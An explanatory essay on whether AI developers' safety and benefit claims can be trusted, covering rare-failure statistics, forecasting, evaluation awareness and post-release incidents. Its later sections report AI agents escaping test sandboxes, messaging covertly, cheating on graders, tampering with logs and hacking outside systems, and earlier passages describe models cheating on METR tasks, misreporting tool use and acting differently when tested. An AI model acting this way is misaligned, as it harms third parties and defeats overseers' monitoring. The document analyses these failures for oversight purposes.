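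If AI is similar, concern for reputation will discourage developers from overstating benefits more than from understating risks. A hospital that buys a model because of an inflated claim about diagnosis will discover the problem and may cancel its contract. If the developer instead understated the chance that somebody else would use the model to make a weapon, a customer whose model works well has less reason to leave. However, a catastrophe could harm customers too, and many might leave a developer after a serious incident.

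Employees can see records that outsiders can't, and a developer that expects them to speak out has a reason to be truthful. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, compared with about 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the main financial regulator. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

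The AI industry has a few well-known examples but no comparable count. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements. A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They noted that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. California has since added some protection. It can still be hard for outsiders to judge a dispute about confidential information, as with the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed over suspected leaks.

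### Do developers exaggerate the danger?

Some critics instead accuse AI companies of overstating risks. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it.

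A developer could gain from exaggerating the dangers of its models. A model that is too dangerous to release sounds powerful, which may attract investors and governments. When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in 2019 because of possible misuse, critics accused it of seeking publicity. A company that warns of many dangers is also harder to blame if one of them occurs. New safety rules could also protect a large developer, which can afford lawyers and testing teams that a smaller rival cannot.

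Regulation can favour large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites' use of outside technology suppliers after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining relative to smaller suppliers. Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising.

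This shows that a large company might benefit from strict rules, but not that AI companies exaggerate dangers to get them. Several facts fit the accusation poorly. California's SB 53, for example, burdens large developers more than small ones. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in 2024, while Anthropic gave the amended version only cautious support. A company trying to burden its rivals would have had reason to campaign for the bill. But companies might warn about danger in general while opposing any specific rule that would cost them money. The public evidence about their motives consists mainly of statements by people who favour or oppose regulation, and cannot settle the matter.

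A developer can also exaggerate one danger while understating another. Saying that future AI could end civilisation makes its technology sound important without delaying any product, whereas reporting that the model it plans to release next week has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster could stop the release. Developers therefore have the most reason to overstate distant risks from AI in general and to understate the present risks of their own models, which are the main subject of a safety case.

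A warning is more believable if the developer has given something up because of it. OpenAI's pause of many Astra workloads was expensive, whatever publicity it brought. Infocom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said no security incident had prompted the decision. Such delays are better evidence of concern than a speech, although outsiders cannot easily check what they cost or whether the company had other reasons for them.

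## How well can risks and benefits be forecast before release?

Even a developer with no reason to mislead would struggle to forecast what its model will do. The most important failures may be too rare to appear in any test, and a model that passes every test may behave differently once people start using it.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and the model fails none of them. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of 3,000 passes in a row is (1 − p)^3000, and statisticians look for the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

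(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1 per cent

If a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. At any higher rate, the developer would have seen at least one failure more than 95 times in 100. A rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures if customers used the model 10 million times. The true number may be far lower, but the developer cannot rule out 10,000 from these tests alone. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, it would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

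The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios, each worded 100 ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the developer has only 30 independent tests and the upper bound is about 10 per cent.

Testers can also miss failures by asking each question only once. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but when the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of them. The figure for the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, rose from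 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

These percentages do not apply to commercial frontier models, which usually have filters around them, but the effect of scale does. A model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will give one such answer a day on average.

### Estimating failures too rare to test for

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures without running millions of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured what they call the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest probabilities in a set of queries rise in a regular way as the set grows, so they could extrapolate from a small set to a large one:

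- They estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each query in a test set, for example 900 queries.
- They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). On this scale, the highest values should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them.
- They fit a line to the ten highest scores.
- They extend the line to estimate the most dangerous query in a much larger set, such as 90,000.

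From these estimates they can also calculate the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A small risk per query adds up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 63 per cent.

When the group forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of its forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of set sizes, 72 per cent of its forecasts of the most dangerous query were that close. The average error over this wider range corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. About a third underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

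Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, extrapolated to query sets at most 1,000 times as large as the ones they tested. A large deployment would require a longer extrapolation. They also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, but attackers change their methods when the first ones fail.

Angell and colleagues estimate rare failures in another way. They alter the model's internal workings so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. Suppose 40 per cent of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 4,000 times as likely as it would be from the original model. The original model's failure rate is then 0.4 ÷ 4,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needs about 500 answers, where ordinary sampling would need about 5,000 to 10,000. It also requires access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor could not use it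 on a closed model without the developer's help. The group also found that an innocuous rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the failure rate for another.

A third method needs only the ability to send prompts and read answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) find the prompts that produce the worst answers, search around them for prompts that produce still worse ones, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, answers as bad as those in the final group have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 answers, they estimated how often models produce extremely long output, which is expensive but rarely dangerous. Their prompts come from a mathematical procedure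 instead of real users, and they warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in practice.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests resemble real use more closely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers take conversations that users had with an existing model, remove the last answer and have the new model answer instead. An automated grader measures how often the new model misbehaves, and that rate is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to users' conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

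OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, and forecast their rates by replaying conversations. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common 84 per cent of the time. For forbidden content, such as sexual material, the paper also compared this method with the difficult prompts that OpenAI uses for system cards and launch decisions. Replaying conversations gave the right direction 92 per cent of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

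A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, scored no worse on average than the forecast based on replayed conversations. Replaying helped mainly where behaviour had changed a lot, which is where a warning is most useful.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live environments, which engineers could reduce. They finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates but had updated their method after the model's release, so these were not strictly advance forecasts.

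OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times in a day of a billion messages. For rarer and more serious harm, the company still relies on adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke failures. Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method without seeing private conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of chats, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI data.

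### How tests differ from use

A model may be able to do more in use than it did in testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task in its main cyber tests so that it can compare old models with new ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. In larger exercises AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects recent models would improve further with more.

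The model may also change after testing. AISI first tested one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Customers may also fine-tune the model or connect it to tools that did not exist when it was tested.

Evaluation awareness is a different problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from tests or from real use. The model labelled almost 100 per cent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed real conversations. Replaying real conversations therefore seems to remove most of the clues that a model is being tested.

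*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects similar findings from Anthropic. Researchers there found internal signs that a model suspected it was being tested in about 26 per cent of problems from a popular coding benchmark, 16 per cent of a set of tests for destructive coding, and under 1 per cent of real conversations. Models mention such suspicions less often in their written reasoning, so a developer that reads only the reasoning will miss many cases.

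Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes what a model does. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. Anthropic saw a weaker effect in Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports that inhibiting the model's awareness of tests led to "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, but had little effect on other results. Anthropic says this could have an innocent explanation, because wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, and it might do the same with real users.

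A difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use affects some safety claims more than others. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use. Suppose a model deceives its testers 5 per cent of the time and the developer's limit is 10 per cent. If the differential is minus 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent, and the model exceeds a limit it appeared to meet. Claims that a model rarely deceives people or hides its abilities are the most exposed, because a model that recognised a test would have most reason to suppress those behaviours. A claim that a model can do something is much more reliable, because doing it once in a test shows that the model is able to do it.

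The developer has to compare a model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in realistic conditions, because running the same test more often does not reveal the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models and says developers should specify which form of evaluation awareness they measured, since a safety claim based on a benchmark can otherwise mislead.

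### One model, three measurements

Even a simple measure of ability can depend on how the tester scores it. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

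| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The estimates range from about a day and a half of human work to more than six working weeks. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work. Each method has some merit, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task honestly, but finding and exploiting a flaw in the test is also a skill that matters for security.

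METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. METR had also supported its judgement that an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was a low-risk improvement by noting that the model's result was on trend. Its estimate for that model was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

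METR also found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of observed misbehaviour is therefore ambiguous, and METR says only deep access to a developer's internal systems could show whether a model behaves well or hides its misbehaviour.

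### How forecasts of AI ability have fared

Readers need to know how reliable trends are if judgements about risk rest on them. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

A small change in the assumed doubling time has a large effect on the forecast. Models that can complete one-hour tasks today would be able to complete tasks of about 2.8 hours in a year if task length doubles every eight months, or about 5.9 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. A safety margin that a developer expected to last 12 months at the slower rate would last about seven months at the faster one.

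AISI had checked whether its trend depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check could only show that the line fitted past models well. AISI does not know whether the two later models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its tests are also reaching their limit, as they include only six tasks of eight hours or more. Success on the tests does not show that a model would succeed against a real company, because the tests of full network attacks used small networks without active defences.

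Expert forecasts have also tended to be too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel, including AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions), to predict the best score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

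A reader noted in a comment under the article that the test contained only 15 problems, so a score of 33 per cent means the model solved five. Earlier models had already solved three different problems between them. With so few problems, the 95 per cent interval around the new score runs from about 12 to 62 per cent. The forecast was still wrong, but the result is weaker evidence of a sudden leap than the percentages make it appear. In earlier research, the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

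In a survey that began in April 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast how long a task the best AI model would be able to complete by the end of the year with an 80 per cent success rate. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

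These misses were in forecasts of test scores. A model can do very well on tests without changing much in the world, so the misses do not prove that every forecast of AI will be too low.

### Do chatbots help novices in a laboratory?

A safety case covering known biological weapons depends partly on how much a model helps people with little training. Tests of a model's knowledge cannot settle this, because laboratory work also requires skill with physical materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on the question. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for recreating a virus. Some, chosen at random, had access to AI models, and the rest had only the internet.

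Four participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the whole sequence, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The study would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of such a low success rate.

The researchers had more data on the five individual tasks. The group with AI did better on four of them, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made novices anywhere from somewhat less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

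AISI reached a more worrying result with a different measure. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a result from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*: non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. Writing a plan comes before carrying it out, so both results can be right. A developer trying to show that its model is harmless would cite the trial, while a company selling safeguards would cite AISI.

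The trial also aged quickly. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, about half a year after testing models from mid-2025. It is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests had not yet made novices competent in the laboratory, but much weaker evidence about models released since.

### Do coding tools save time?

Benefits can be just as hard to predict, even when people use the product every day. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers expected AI tools to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with the tools. Afterwards, they still believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster.

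The sample was small, and the 95 per cent interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent. The result also applies only to expert programmers using tools from early 2025. It is still a strong reason to doubt benefit claims based on surveys, because these users believed the tools had sped them up when they had slowed them down.

METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggests that the tools had improved. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include no effect. METR also found that between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the true benefit was larger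 than the measured one.

AI can also save programmers time without producing better software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. An AI developer could honestly quote the 180 per cent figure as a measure of productivity even if users had gained little. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since a company may write software only for its own use, but they are a better measure of benefit than lines of code.

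### What uncertainty does to credibility

When estimates vary widely, an author can choose favourable assumptions without lying. One writer could accurately report that AI made no significant difference to novices in the biology trial, and another that it may have made them 2.6 times as successful. A developer could describe GPT-5.6 Sol as an 11-hour model in a safety document and a 270-hour model in a presentation to investors. METR published all three estimates and identified its standard method, so readers can see how much the figure depends on the choice of method. They could not see this if a developer chose its method after seeing the results and reported only one figure.

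Developers have more freedom to choose favorable values when an estimate has several steps. Suppose a developer calculates the chance of a catastrophe by multiplying five uncertain factors, and halves the middle estimate for each. Each choice may be defensible, but the result is 1/32 of what the middle estimates would give. That difference could easily reverse the outcome of a break-even calculation, even though a reader would find no false statement in it.

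When estimates of a risk span a wide range, the midpoint can understate the expected harm. Suppose experts consider four values for the chance of a disaster equally likely: 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.03 per cent, but expected harm depends on the average, which is about 0.28 per cent, or nine times as high, because the largest value dominates. A developer that is very unsure about a risk should therefore usually report a higher expected harm than one that has the same central estimate but is more certain. A small chance of an enormous benefit can likewise dominate a calculation of expected benefits.

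Claims that people can test soon deserve more trust than distant ones. Williams and colleagues could compare their forecasts with real conversations as soon as OpenAI released the model, and they reported a 21-fold error. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, which it defined roughly as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert gave 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039 and the same chance that it comes after 2065. It may be decades before anyone can check that forecast. Near-term forecasts are often wrong too, as the panel's were, but an author who expects to be checked within months has a reason to be careful, and readers soon learn how far to trust the next forecast.

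A submission may also compare a benefit and a risk that are uncertain to very different degrees. A hospital can measure within months how many minutes a model saves its doctors, but nobody can measure the chance that the same model will help someone cause a mass killing. A reader may give the benefit more weight simply because it comes with a precise number. In other cases the risk is easier to measure, as when a developer compares a well-measured rate of misbehaviour with a cure that may or may not arrive in 20 years.

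### Precaution or release in stages

One response to this uncertainty is precaution, which means holding back until there is better evidence of safety. In the well-known version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting can be worthwhile even for someone who does not mind taking risks, if the decision is irreversible and new information is coming.

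Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and producing $10 billion of benefits, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion loss. Releasing it now has an expected value of $9 billion minus $5 billion, or $4 billion. Suppose also that waiting a year costs $2 billion. If the developer learns during that year whether the model is safe, and releases it only if it is, the expected value is $9 billion minus $2 billion, or $7 billion. If the developer learns nothing, waiting reduces the expected value from $4 billion to $2 billion.

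The case for precaution depends on three assumptions: that waiting will teach people something or give them time to build better safeguards, that the losses from delay will be smaller than the harm it might prevent, and that a less careful company will not release an equivalent model in the meantime. Calling for caution achieves little unless it changes a decision. A higher risk rating, such as the one Anthropic gave misalignment in August, does not by itself delay a release.

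The alternative is to release a model in stages and learn from each one. A developer might begin with 10,000 uses, continue to a million and then allow 100 million. If the model fails once in a million uses, the chance of a failure is 1 per cent in the first stage and 63 per cent in the second. A developer that started with 100 million uses could expect about 100 failures in its first stage.

Staged release works if early failures are small enough to recover from, if someone notices them, and if that person has the authority to stop the next stage. The developer must be able to withdraw the model, which is impossible once the weights are published. The early users must also resemble the later ones. A developer that first gives a cyber-capable model to trusted security teams will learn how well it finds flaws, but not much about how criminals would misuse it.

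Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. A low rate of misbehaviour in the first two weeks after release is therefore weak evidence about the rate over the following year.

Learning from failures is a reasonable plan when a failure means a rude answer or faulty code. When a single failure could start an epidemic, the developer might not learn that the model is dangerous until the disaster happens. The developer can combine staged release for repairable harm with precaution for irreparable harm, but it has to decide which kind a new model could cause before it has much evidence about either.

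## How have AI developers' claims held up afterwards?

OpenAI's claims have the best-documented record so far. After its agents broke out of a test in July 2026, the company published a long account of the failure, outside researchers examined part of it, and California later sued.

### What OpenAI had said about its testing

OpenAI had assured several audiences that it developed its models securely. Its 2025 report for the Paris AI summit described the security of its research supercomputers. Later that year, OpenAI made binding security commitments to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office had to clear the company's restructuring. These included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico.

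The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI also assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. OpenAI's own wording may have been more guarded than the state's summary. If the summary is fair, OpenAI was claiming both that its sandboxes would contain its agents and that its staff would notice if an agent got out.

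### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so it depended on the sandbox to contain them. Agents could install software from an internal server but were not supposed to use it to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes the following events, some of which took place in earlier training runs:

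- 8 May: an agent with an impossible task tries to get through the server to the internet, and fails.
- 12–13 May: agents begin leaving notes for one another on the server.
- 26 May: agents reach the internet through a flaw in the server. Around the same time, an internal team sees an agent using the notes and getting online without permission.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop.
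- 5 July: after the server fails, staff discover that agents had gained an administrator's control of it. They take it offline and fix several weaknesses. Cyber tests resume two days later.
- 8 July: agents get online again through a different flaw.
- 11–13 July: agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 19–20 July: another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably behind the attack.

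The sandbox failed to contain the agents. OpenAI's monitoring worked in part. Its tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but staff misjudged the first. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand in early July what the agents' notes meant. An internal team saw an agent online without permission around 26 May, but OpenAI did not begin to contain the problem until 20 July, about 55 days later. A safety case that relies on monitoring has to show both that a tool will raise an alert and that someone will understand it and act on it.

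OpenAI has conceded much of this, writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

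OpenAI's public account also changed. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July under a headline about partnering with Hugging Face to address it. Five weeks later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's models had used unauthorised channels to communicate and had acted against the goals of their tasks. The technical report, published the same day, still describes the test environment as "secure" in a heading.

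The technical report also contains new assurances. OpenAI estimates that models are over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. It also reran some of the July activity through the automated reviewer in its products, and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both results are plausible, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. They also concern customers' use of its products, while the failed assurances concerned its own tests.

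### What METR and Redwood could confirm

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they explicitly note it.

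In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Log tampering is especially serious for a safety case because investigators and monitoring systems depend on logs to find out what an agent did.

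The outside investigation supports the central facts in OpenAI's account, but it covers a limited period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The web version by Wijk and colleagues lists a longer period, starting on 26 June. Both periods leave out May, when the agents first communicated and got online, and the week in which OpenAI discovered its part in the attack. The investigation therefore provides little evidence about who at OpenAI knew of the problem before July, or whether the company's earlier assurances were sincere.

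### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. In the complaint, he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The incidents vary, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI told a regulator with the power to demand answers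 about a much larger problem than it had described to the public.

California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from the regulator. It says the company answered its subpoenas with a little public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives this alleged obstruction as much prominence as the hacking. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

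The state and OpenAI also disagree about how OpenAI found out. The state alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes the company's own alert on 19 July and says its staff messaged Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, so it detected the attack before OpenAI did on either account.

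The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a provision on public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It does not cite SB 53, and IBTimes UK describes only the unfair competition and nuisance claims. SB 53 could still matter because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so the state can rely on breaches of other laws. A watchdog group had accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53 over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law* (2026).

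Under the Unfair Competition Law, California generally has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, but not that the speaker meant to deceive them. The state could therefore win without proving that anyone at OpenAI had lied.

California wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every person who received a misleading statement. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more.

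OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had responded with detailed reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other developers have had similar incidents, which may show that the problem is hard to prevent, but does not show that OpenAI's assurances were accurate.

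No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK described the filing. A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter, but it did not mention any action by the court.

### The delayed notice to Australia

OpenAI's agents also reached a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI notified Australia late. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Until a website's operator hears about such an intrusion, it may not know to check what the agents saw or close the route they used.

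OpenAI may have given notice late because its monitoring failed to detect what its agents had done. It may also have known and waited, which would mean that the monitoring worked but the company withheld an unfavourable fact. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know when OpenAI's staff first learned of the access.

### Anthropic's breaches and its risk ratings

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that the tests dated back to April and that Anthropic had configured them wrongly. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

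Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in its report on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and again in its June system card for Mythos 5. The public, customers and governments read these documents. The breaches do not prove the rating wrong, because it concerned contributions to a catastrophe and nobody has described them as catastrophic. A model can also break into a real system because it believes the system is part of the exercise, without planning to sabotage its developer.

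They do count against Anthropic's monitoring, which had missed some of them for months. Anthropic had admitted monitoring errors in its report on Mythos Preview, so anyone who read the whole report would have been less surprised in July than someone who read only the words "very low".

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, staff gave agents real capabilities in a test they expected to be isolated, but the agents could reach the outside world. OpenAI has since faced an independent investigation and a state lawsuit, while most of the public information about Anthropic's breaches comes from Anthropic.

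### Cruise's false report to the road safety regulator

Some older cases have led to a settlement, a published study or an admission of guilt. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, described the collision but left out the dragging.

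California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met with regulators the day after the crash. The firm blamed poor leadership and errors of judgement, and did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead. In 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence the investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, after an earlier $1.5 million civil penalty. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

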